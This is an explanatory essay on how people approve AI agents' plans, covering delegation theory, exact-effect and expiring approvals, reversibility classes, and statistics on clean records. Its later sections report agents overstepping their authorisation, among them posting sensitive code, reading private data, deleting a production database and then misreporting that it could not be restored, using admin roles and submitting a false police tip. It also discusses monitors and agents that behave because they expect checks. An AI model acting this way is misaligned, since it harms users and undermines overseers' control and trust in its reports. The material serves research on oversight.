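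Dräger and colleagues measure how restrictive a multi-strategy is by assigning a *penalty* to each action it rules out, and they look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total. If every action has a penalty of 1, ruling out north adds 1 to the total. Under a looser limit of 16 moves, the robot may go north too, and the total is 0. A reviewer can put higher penalties on actions that the executor is likely to need. The total can be a plain sum over all situations or a sum weighted by how often the executor would run into each prohibition.

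Soundness in this example is weaker than the worst-case rule because it takes the worst case over the controller's choices but the average over chance. An unlucky robot can therefore take more than 5 moves. This is reasonable for a company that has good records of disk failures but no idea what its agent might choose. A reviewer who wants to guarantee a minimum result for every execution has to assume the worst about chance as well.

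Finding the best multi-strategy is *NP-hard*, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Dräger and colleagues prove this by showing that one special case is the *knapsack problem* of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit.

A storage version shows the difficulty. Suppose the engineer can tolerate a total loss of 5 and is thinking of granting three freedoms, whose worst losses add up:

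| Freedom | Value | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | 5 | 3 |
| Choose the cut-off date | 6 | 4 |
| Compress images | 4 | 2 |

If the engineer first grants the most valuable freedom, the choice of date, it uses 4 of the 5 available and neither of the others fits. Granting the other two instead uses exactly 5 and is worth 9. Anyone can check all eight combinations of three freedoms, but 40 freedoms have over a trillion.

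Dräger and colleagues hand the search to a solver for *mixed integer linear programs*, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each action a in each situation s, the unknown y(s,a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Another unknown, x(s), stands for the worst average result from situation s onwards. The solver minimises the total penalty under conditions that include these:

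- x(start) ≥ b, where b is the required result.
- Every situation has at least one allowed action.
- x(s) ≤ r(s,a) + Σ P(t | s,a) × x(t) + (1 − y(s,a)), for every action a.

In the last condition, r(s,a) is the immediate result of the action, and the sum averages over the situations t that may follow. The condition keeps x(s) from exceeding what the worst allowed action would give. If the multi-strategy rules the action out, the final term adds 1, and the condition no longer limits x(s) because the method first rescales all results to less than 1. The same condition applies to the environment's moves, but without the final term, since the reviewer can't rule those moves out.

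These solvers improve their answer step by step, and every intermediate answer is sound. A reviewer who runs out of time therefore gets an approval that is safe but narrower than necessary, which is better than one that is broader but unsafe.

The method needs exact probabilities. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, require only a range for each one, but the multi-strategy must be sound for every value in the range. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of taking the lowest expected value over a set of distributions is cautious in the same way. In the paper's example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. Its fast move reaches the goal with probability 0.78 ± ε, while its medium move is safer but has to work twice. If ε is 0.1, the solver allows only the fast move. Better measurement that reduces ε to 0.05 lets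 the solver allow both moves, even though the robot is no more reliable.

There may also be no single widest approval. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example with two risky actions in different situations. Allowing either one alone keeps the overall risk within the limit, but allowing both doesn't. The reviewer must decide which freedom matters more before any calculation can determine which action to allow.

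The main obstacle is writing the model, because someone has to list every situation, every action and its likely results. Size is less of a problem, since Huynh and colleagues handle models with hundreds of thousands of situations on an ordinary laptop. People have built such models for aircraft collision avoidance and warehouse robots, but the engineer doesn't have one for "delete unused files".

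### Quotas that make every agent behave

Economists have studied a similar problem, called *delegation*, since the 1970s. A principal (here, the reviewer) lets an agent (the executor) make a decision because the agent can see circumstances that the principal can't. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions and can only limit its options. The options that remain form the *delegation set*. With a larger set, the agent can make better use of what it knows, but it also has more freedom to act on its biases.

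When the reviewer doesn't know what the agent's biases are, *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) looks for the rule that does best against the worst type of agent the reviewer might have. It considers agents that make many similar decisions, such as a teacher who grades a class. The school may not know whether the teacher is harsh, lenient or fond of extremes, but it can fix how many students get each grade. The teacher can then only choose who gets which grade, and any teacher who thinks better students deserve higher grades will rank the students honestly, whichever of these biases they have. Frankel calls a rule *aligned delegation* if it leads every type of agent to act as though it shared the preferences of the principal (here, the school).

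Ranking works only if the agent sees all the cases before deciding any. If cases arrive one at a time, the reviewer can instead set a *quota*, which is a list of actions that the agent must use once each, in any order.

Frankel's two-decision example can be applied to the storage bill. Suppose the agent deals with two folders in turn and chooses what share of each to archive. It should archive the unused share, which only the agent can see and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The loss from an error is the square of its size. An engineer who had to decide without the agent would archive half of each folder, with an average loss of 1/12 per folder.

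The best quota tells the agent to archive 3/8 of one folder and 5/8 of the other. The agent archives 3/8 of the first folder if less than half of it is unused, and 5/8 otherwise. When the first folder gets the lower share, its unused part averages 1/4. When the second folder gets the lower share, its unused part averages 1/2, because the agent must give it the remaining share regardless of its contents. Each case happens half the time, so folders that get the lower share are 3/8 unused on average, which makes 3/8 the right lower share for the quota.

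An agent that loves archiving and one that dislikes it make the same choices under this quota. The engineer gains 18.75% of what a perfectly loyal agent with complete freedom would have added. If the agent could see both folders first, the best list would be 1/3 and 2/3, and the gain would be 33%. Two folders leave little room for judgement, but over many independent decisions the gain approaches 100%.

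Frankel's proof that no other rule has a better worst case needs two assumptions. The first is that the agent and reviewer both want more archiving where more is unused. When decisions are made in sequence, they must also agree on how to weigh the current case against an unknown later one, which Frankel ensures by assuming squared losses. The second is that some possible agents care almost only about the total amount of archiving. Under a more flexible rule, such an agent would push the total to its limit whatever the folders contained, so the reviewer loses nothing by fixing the total in advance at a better level.

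The reviewer can give the agent more freedom if the reviewer knows more about the agent's bias. Suppose every possible agent wants to archive too much or too little by the same amount in each folder. The best rule is then a *budget*, which fixes only the total and lets the agent divide it among the folders. With two folders, this raises the gain from 18.75% to 25%. A budget would do badly with an agent that prefers to treat all folders alike.

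None of this protects the engineer from sabotage. An agent that wanted to archive the files in use would give the larger share to the wrong folder, and the average loss would be 56% higher than if the engineer had archived half of each. Frankel also takes the worst case only over the agent's preferences and averages over circumstances, so the quota can still force the agent to archive 3/8 of a folder in which every file is in use. That is a nuisance for archiving, but it means a reviewer shouldn't impose a quota on deletions.

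### When a wider approval is safer

*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) studies a single decision in which the reviewer knows which option the agent would choose if everything were allowed, but not which it would choose if that option were forbidden. The paper proves that there is always a *convex* delegation set (the set of options the reviewer allows) whose worst case is at least as good as that of any other set. A convex set that allows two options also allows everything between them, so for a decision about one number it is a range with no gaps.

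Suppose the engineer lets the agent archive files untouched for one year or for five years, but nothing in between, and the agent would prefer three years. The engineer can't predict which of the two the agent will pick. If the engineer also allows everything in between, the agent will pick three. If the engineer's preferences have a single peak, three is at least as good for the engineer as the worse of one and five, so allowing the values in between never makes the worst case worse.

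The theorem assumes a single peak, but this assumption often fails in software. Moving a database to a new server may be fine, and so may leaving it where it is, while moving half of it is worse than either. In that case the gap should stay. The theorem also assumes that the reviewer has probabilities for the circumstances, and that options appeal less to the agent the further they are from its favourite. The reviewer doesn't have to know the favourite exactly; knowing a set that contains it is enough.

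More surprisingly, not knowing the agent's preferences can be a reason to allow more. Suppose a plan has two settings that can each go up or down. The agent wants some change, which could equally well be in any direction and of any size up to 1. The engineer wants a change in the same direction but only λ times as large. If the engineer knows that a restricted agent will choose the nearest allowed option, the best rule is to cap the size of the change at λ/(2 − λ). If the engineer doesn't know that, the answer is all or nothing:

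| λ | Best cap if the agent's preferences are known | Best rule if they are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | Allow no change |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | Allow any change |

A cap on the size of changes may lead an agent that wants a larger change to pick one that points well away from the right direction. Without the cap, the agent makes too large a change, but in the right direction. When λ is above 1/2, the engineer prefers the oversized change, and the approval then covers changes that the engineer would not choose under any circumstances.

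A similar result applies to plans with many settings. If the agent and reviewer disagree about only a few settings, limiting those can lead the agent to distort the ones they agree on. Alonso and colleagues show that giving the agent complete freedom is best once there are somewhat more than 12 agreed settings for each disputed one, assuming squared costs and circumstances spread almost evenly. A later version of *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) describes this as a form of the "ally principle", the idea of giving more freedom to those who share one's aims.

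These results are a reason to be wary of piecemeal restrictions. In Dantas and colleagues' survey, some agents kept finding other unsafe routes when something blocked them, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But complete freedom is safe in these examples only because the engineer knows what the agent would do with it, and nobody knows what a language model would do with it in an unfamiliar folder. The results also average over circumstances, so they give a rare irreversible loss as little weight as the expected-execution rule does.

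The best form of approval depends on what the reviewer doesn't know. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reviewer who knows the agent's bias but not how likely each circumstance is. Circumstances run from 0 to 1, and the agent always wants an action that is higher by b than the one the reviewer wants. The reviewer minimises the largest possible regret. The best fixed rule is again all or nothing, with complete freedom for the agent if b is at most 1/2 and an action dictated by the reviewer otherwise. When b is exactly 1/2, both options have a largest possible regret of 1/4.

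The reviewer can lower the worst regret to 3/16 by randomizing: dictating 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise letting the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The best random rule always allows one low default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a range beyond that. The forbidden actions form the kind of gap that Alonso and colleagues would fill. An engineer would have trouble using such a rule, because an agent that can resubmit a plan can keep trying until the random draw permits it.

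*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) comes closest to the situation of someone supervising an AI agent, because its AI may be fully aligned or may want to do harm, and nobody knows which. The AI advises a doctor on which patients to treat. A correct treatment is worth 1 and an unnecessary one costs 1. The doctor knows what share of patients need treatment, so the AI can lie only in ways that fit that total. Suppose 25% need it, and the doctor gives the AI only a piece of information that singles out 1% of the patients. A hostile AI can then cause unnecessary treatment of at most that 1%. Enlarging the group improves the best case but also worsens the worst case.

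In the storage case, the equivalent is to let the agent decide about one folder and keep everything in the others. Unlike Frankel's quota, this protects against sabotage, but it works only if the reviewer has a clear default for the remaining cases. If half the patients need treatment, for example, there is no clear default, and the AI can tip the decision for either the 1% or the other 99%.

Limiting the agent's scope also lowers the standard it has to meet. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, whereas delegating some can be worthwhile even if the agent is misaligned, provided it is capable enough. This argument is based on expected value, so a reviewer who judges plans by their worst case would still want a cap on what the agent may do.

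### One exact effect

Most people who approve an agent's plans cannot write down a game or a distribution of circumstances, so they use simpler limits, each of which removes a different part of the admissible set.

The tightest limit is to approve a result instead of a goal. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recommends that an approval name one exact effect on one exact state of the system. In its example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz, and the approval lists the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a *hash* of the questions, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits them. The engineer's approval would list the 4,112 files to delete. This rules out every execution that deletes any other file and leaves the agent with minor choices, such as the order of deletion.

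A correct command can do more than its text suggests. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database contains a *trigger*, a rule that runs automatically when certain data change, and the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. The command still matches the approval and reports success.

The EffectMatch system runs the command inside a transaction, which the database can still cancel. It then compares all the changes it can observe with the approved list and cancels everything if they differ. This rules out executions with observable side effects that weren't approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers tried.

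This comparison requires someone other than the agent to supply the list of approved changes. Otherwise, it shows only that the agent did what it said it would. The system must also be able to hold the changes back, and it can't recall a payment request that has already gone to a bank. If the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and stops the work that depends on that outcome, so that the agent doesn't pay twice.

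### Approvals that run out

An exact approval can still permit an execution at the wrong time. The slides suggest that an approval expire after 15 minutes and work only once. Expiry prevents late executions, and single use prevents repeats, including when an agent retries a job that had already succeeded.

How long an approval should last depends on how fast conditions change. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, replayed approvals in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Every approval was correct when issued, but eight simulator steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct, depending on the system.

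One proposal is to give each approval its own lifetime, equal to the margin of safety divided by the recent rate of change, up to a maximum. If a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 6%, and its loss rate has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. This rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. It relies on the near future resembling the recent past, so a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval before its lifetime ends.

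Alternatively, the software can check again just before it acts. In the quiz example, it confirms that the questions still have the same hash, that the student hasn't started and that nobody has published the quiz. For the storage bill, it would confirm that nobody has opened a listed file since the engineer saw the list. Rechecking rules out executions in which the circumstances behind the approval have changed, however recently. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that checking and using the approval should be a single uninterruptible step, since otherwise something can change between them.

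*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, something invalidated an approval after a reviewer had given it. The paper's system held back 14 of the affected actions and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how much it would help in practice.

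A failed check should send the plan back to the reviewer. According to the slides, the agent should stop, report what changed and propose a new exact effect without carrying it out, and nobody should treat a reviewer's absence as approval. This rules out executions in which the agent applies an old approval to new facts, but it causes more interruptions. The developer whose test copy contained junctions expected to lose about 7,300 files. If the software had counted the files first and found 55,550, it could have stopped and asked.

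### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

A reviewer who can't check every effect can at least separate the permanent ones. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes of action and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Putting back exactly what was there | Act, then notify |
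| R2: compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4: irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

Under this policy, a general approval such as "tidy up the storage" no longer covers irreversible executions, each of which needs its own approval. The UT Austin slides have a similar scale and require two people to agree before an agent permanently deletes data.

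An action can have several effects, so *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies the worst-case rule to each tool and rates it by its least reversible effect. Waghmare and Sufi also assign each action the highest class that applies, and they treat any unfamiliar action as R4.

They set three conditions for calling an action restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The last condition matters because deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it. The classes don't measure how much harm an action does before someone reverses it, so a reviewer who uses a floor has to consider that separately.

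The ratings are rough. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi rated a sample again, also with AI suggestions, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The right class can also depend on what the agent has already done. Sending a message is more dangerous once the agent has read private data, because the message may leak it.

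In a test on recorded agent runs, a version that takes this into account would have stopped to ask before all 29 harmful actions that could be traced to an attack, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before any change. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats web visits as a possible way to leak data. But over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

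An engineer can sometimes move an action to a safer class instead of forbidding it. If the software copies the unused files somewhere the agent can't reach, and confirms the copy before deleting anything, the deletion becomes restorable. The broad plan's worst case is then roughly the effort of putting the files back, rather than −1,000. For many storage jobs, this is probably a better use of the engineer's time than arguing over the plan's wording.

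In the worst case, an agent that is free to undo its own mistakes can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's change by restoring the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. The engineer may therefore want the agent to ask before it restores anything that others have changed since it was saved.

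## How often AI agents depart from approved plans

A limit that exists only in a plan's wording protects the engineer only if the agent follows it. The worst-case rule assumes that the agent will choose an execution the plan permits. The expected-execution rule can account for departures from the plan, but the engineer then needs to know how often agents depart and how bad the results tend to be. Three experiments from autumn 2026 provide some frequencies.

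### Following a declared plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents carry out the steps they have just announced. The agent wrote a plan for a task and got it back as part of its instructions. It then worked as usual, choosing one action at a time and looking at the result before choosing the next. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. A program then compared the declared steps with the agent's actions. It counted the plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

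The tasks came from four established benchmarks. This is the percentage of runs in which each model kept its plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

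Agents followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, the DeepSeek model followed 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% of those with four or five, and 6% of those with more than ten. Part of this drop occurs because a longer plan has more steps to get wrong. An agent that followed each step with probability 0.9, independently, would follow 73% of three-step plans and 59% of five-step plans. The observed drop is steeper, perhaps because tasks that need long plans are also harder.

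These figures don't measure how often agents break approvals. The test is too strict about order, which matters for only a few steps, such as making the backup before deleting the original. If the storage plan lists old logs before duplicate images, an agent that handles the images first does no harm. The test is also too lenient about extra actions, because an agent that copied, checked and deleted in the right order would pass even if it also emailed the payroll to a competitor.

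People also find it hard to say whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement scored only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the percentages are rough. None of the three models was among the strongest available, and stronger ones may keep to their plans better.

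Another language model rated the quality of the household plans, but its ratings barely correlated with whether the agent then succeeded (at most 0.18). A human engineer might judge plans better, but a plan that reads well still seems to be weak evidence that the execution will go well.

Oota and colleagues also built versions in which the software selects the next step, so the agent can't depart from the plan. On the household tasks, the DeepSeek model's success rate rose from 48% to 84% with a version that divides the job into subgoals. It reached 92% with a version that tries several plans and keeps the best run, though that version gets more attempts.

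One of these versions completed every step it planned, but it could rewrite the remaining steps after each result, so a reviewer who approved the first draft could have approved a different plan from the one it carried out. The version closest to following an approved plan wrote all its steps at the start and never revised them. It succeeded 56% of the time, only a little better than an agent that was free to ignore its plan.

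### Going beyond the instructions

A worst-case reviewer cares less about the order of steps than about whether the agent leaves the admissible set. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* measures such departures with AuthorizationBench, whose 286 tasks were built from the paper's 44 real cases, mostly by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

Each task has an instruction, a definition of when the task is finished, and a list of one or more actions that the instruction doesn't cover. In one task, the user wants to know why a program won't compile and tells the agent to consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post sensitive code in a forum reply, then reported the correct fix.

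By design, the test software leaves the unauthorised action possible, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers questions, approves proposals that fall within the task and refuses those that don't. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

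Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. Among runs that completed the task, it was 19.1%, so knowing that an agent finished gives the engineer almost no information about whether it stayed within its instructions. Reasoning effort also made little difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

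Agents took unauthorised actions about as often when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it would not. Across 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rates were 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. In 87 other pairs, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures, such as an old note in memory or a message from someone else, than when an attacker had planted instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

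If agents ignore their instructions in close to one run in five, the engineer can't rely on the archive plan's worst case of −1 until something blocks deletion.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower for agents that asked. But the engineer can't infer that making an agent ask would cut overstepping by a third, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and might have stayed within it anyway. The simulated user was also always available and knew exactly where the limits were, while real users have other things to do and must take time to answer each question.

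The 19.2% figure doesn't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because every task was derived from a case in which some agent overstepped and so contains an opportunity to do it again. But the figure could also be an undercount, because the researchers counted only the violations they had listed in advance and gave each run a five-minute deadline. An agent left alone for a day has many more opportunities to overstep.

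### When a shortcut looks useful

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the Authorization Drift Benchmark, a set of 648 tasks designed to tempt agents to exceed their permissions. Each task has a permitted route that is sufficient but takes some effort, and an unauthorised shortcut that looks helpful. For example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The open contact record contains everything the agent needs, but the agent can also read private customer history and search a manager's mailbox to make the email better.

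They tested 13 models, and in their basic setup the share of runs with an unauthorised step ranged from 3% to 61%. These six cover the range (all figures are percentages of runs):

| Model | Finished the task | Took an unauthorised step | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
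| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

Every model that finished at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in at least 43% of its runs. The model that overstepped least finished barely a quarter of the tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to do anything wrong. Choosing an agent only for its low rate of violations would have meant choosing the least useful one. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed had at least one run that finished without it.

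The most common violation was reading data that the task didn't need. An engineer who checks a plan only for deletions and payments would miss it. These reads usually came in the first half of a run, while agents tended to widen the task itself later.

Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents exceed their limits in normal use. The rates are high partly because of how they chose the tasks. They ran each candidate task eight times and kept it only if an agent exceeded its limits at least twice. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B, which then had the highest rate of all 13 models. When a person checked 20 of the finished tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them. Some of the limits are unwritten professional norms that companies may not share. For example, many companies would be happy for an assistant to look up a customer's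 history before writing to them.

How often agents overstep depends on how often the work offers a tempting shortcut. An engineer would have to measure how often storage jobs offer one.

Imposing more structure had mixed results. When a separate planner wrote the steps and an executor carried them out, Qwen3.6-35B's violation rate fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without violations, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%. For one small model, violations increased. Oota and colleagues got much better results from enforcing plans, but they used different tasks and differently built software, so it isn't safe to assume either that adding a planner has no drawbacks or that it does serious harm.

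### Departures in real use

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Afterwards it wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

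Both of Lemkin's limits were only written instructions. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which enforces one of those limits even if the agent ignores the instruction.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked its model Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked both actions. The first request explicitly asked for read-only access, so it could not be read as permitting administrative control.

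In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. In most cases, a model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company said the effects were minimal.

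Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page. The model clearly departed from its instructions, and nobody could have prevented this by reading them more carefully.

The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't forbid submitting forms, so the false tip was arguably an admissible execution. A reviewer looking for the worst thing those instructions permitted might have found it in advance.

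Companies' monitoring of their own agents is a better source for rates than incident reports, but the rates depend on which sessions are counted. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged and in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This figure is therefore not the rate across all manually approved sessions.

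*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in broader monitoring the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. A completion is a single response, and a long job can contain many. If a job takes 100 responses and the model has a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction in each, this will happen in about 1% of jobs. That is still far below the benchmark rates, as one would expect when most tasks have no restriction to get around.

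### What a clean record can show

A few hundred runs are enough to measure the rate of something that happens a fifth of the time. They are also enough for the careless executions in the storage table, which have a probability of 0.049 and should occur about five times in 100 jobs. The destructive execution has a probability of 0.001, so the engineer will probably see none in a few hundred runs and must decide what to conclude from that.

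Surgeons have the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offers the *rule of three* to surgeons who report that they have never had a disastrous complication. If n cases have produced no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The paper recommends the rule for n above 30.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible p is the value that makes this chance only 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the rule p ≈ 3/n.

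| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,050 | 1 in 350 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The engineer would need roughly 1,050 clean deletion jobs to rule out a chance of destruction above 1 in 350, the level above which archiving has a higher expected value than deleting. Ruling out a chance above the storage table's 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean jobs. A hundred would be weak evidence, because a run of 100 clean jobs would happen 90% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 and 75% of the time if it were 1 in 350.

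It would be a mistake, though, to put the upper limit into the expected-value formula just to be safe. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this can backfire in later decisions, and so can starting from a belief that pretends to know nothing. They recommend using all the information one has. Here is what three estimates imply after 100 jobs without a destructive execution, if any added risk comes out of the careful column:

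| Estimate of the chance of destruction | Value | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the rule of three | 3% | −21.77 | 5.45 |
| Average, if every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at first | 1 in 102 | −1.37 | 5.59 |
| Average, if earlier evidence was worth one disaster in 1,000 jobs | 1 in 1,100 | 7.61 | 5.65 |

The first two estimates support archiving and the third supports deleting, although all three use the same 100 jobs. The decision depends almost entirely on what the engineer believed beforehand. An expected-execution reviewer can't remove this dependence by watching the agent for a few more weeks.

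The rule of three also requires independent runs. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, the three models with the highest rates of overstepping did so in about 83% to 86% of their attempts at tasks where they overstepped at least once. Running ten storage jobs 100 times each is therefore closer to ten observations than to 1,000. The count also more or less starts again when the developer changes the model.

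The limit also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the engineer's checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Checks that only test whether the software still works may catch fewer than half. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 changes to software projects, each of which altered a documented behaviour, and the projects' existing tests passed every time. A deliberate search can also miss failures. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which Claude had reached outside systems, and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

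The most impressive clean record so far comes from OpenAI, whose monitor had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs by early 2026 without one alert at the highest severity, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Even 10 million such runs would put the upper limit on the alert rate at about 3 in 10 million. But this record counts only alerts, and only the most severe ones. The monitor also raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and OpenAI has since disclosed incidents of its own. A similar record would be even weaker evidence about an executor that behaves well because it expects to be checked.

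## What worst-case approval costs

A few hundred clean runs can't rule out a disaster, so the engineer has good reason to judge plans by their worst execution. But this can lead the engineer to refuse a plan that would have gone well, or to narrow it until it achieves less. Checks and questions take time, and the agent often sits idle waiting for an answer. A person who gets too many questions also stops reading them.

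Reducing one of these drawbacks usually makes another worse. Refusing fewer plans means narrowing more plans or asking more questions, and more questions leave less attention for each.

### Refused and narrowed plans

An engineer who follows maximin refuses the archive plan and gives up an expected gain of 5.65. Narrowing "delete unused files" to archiving is the better choice here, though it still lowers the expected gain from 7.52 to 5.65, a loss of 1.87, or about a quarter.

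If an approval sets no limits, every plan includes an intolerable execution, as in the example of the gun and the president. Any floor above −1,000 then rejects every plan, whether it is to delete files, archive them or just correct a typo.

Building the limits that prevent this has drawbacks too. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxing the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is safe, but that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability and that any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

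Strict limits also stop harmless work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier defences with provable guarantees against planted instructions cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The effect depends on the type of work. With Soteria, agents completed a larger share of customer-service tasks but fewer Toolathlon tasks than an unguarded agent.

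### Planning for a few failures at once

Engineers who design supply chains and power grids faced this problem before AI agents existed. A design that survives every possible combination of bad luck may be too expensive for anyone to want. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) gave the problem its usual name, which refers to the performance one gives up under normal conditions to have a solution that still works when the data turn out differently.

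Methods from the 1970s protected against every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at the same time. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the user choose how many could take their worst values at once. This limit, usually written Γ, later became known as a *budget of uncertainty*. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to the number of uncertain quantities restores protection against the full worst case.

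Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each one costs 5 more than expected if it fails. In the full worst case all 20 fail, so the company needs a reserve of 20 × 5 = 100. If the engineer assumes that at most three will fail, the reserve is 3 × 5 = 15. If the company can afford an overrun of 50, it would refuse the plan under the full worst case but approve it if it assumed at most three failures.

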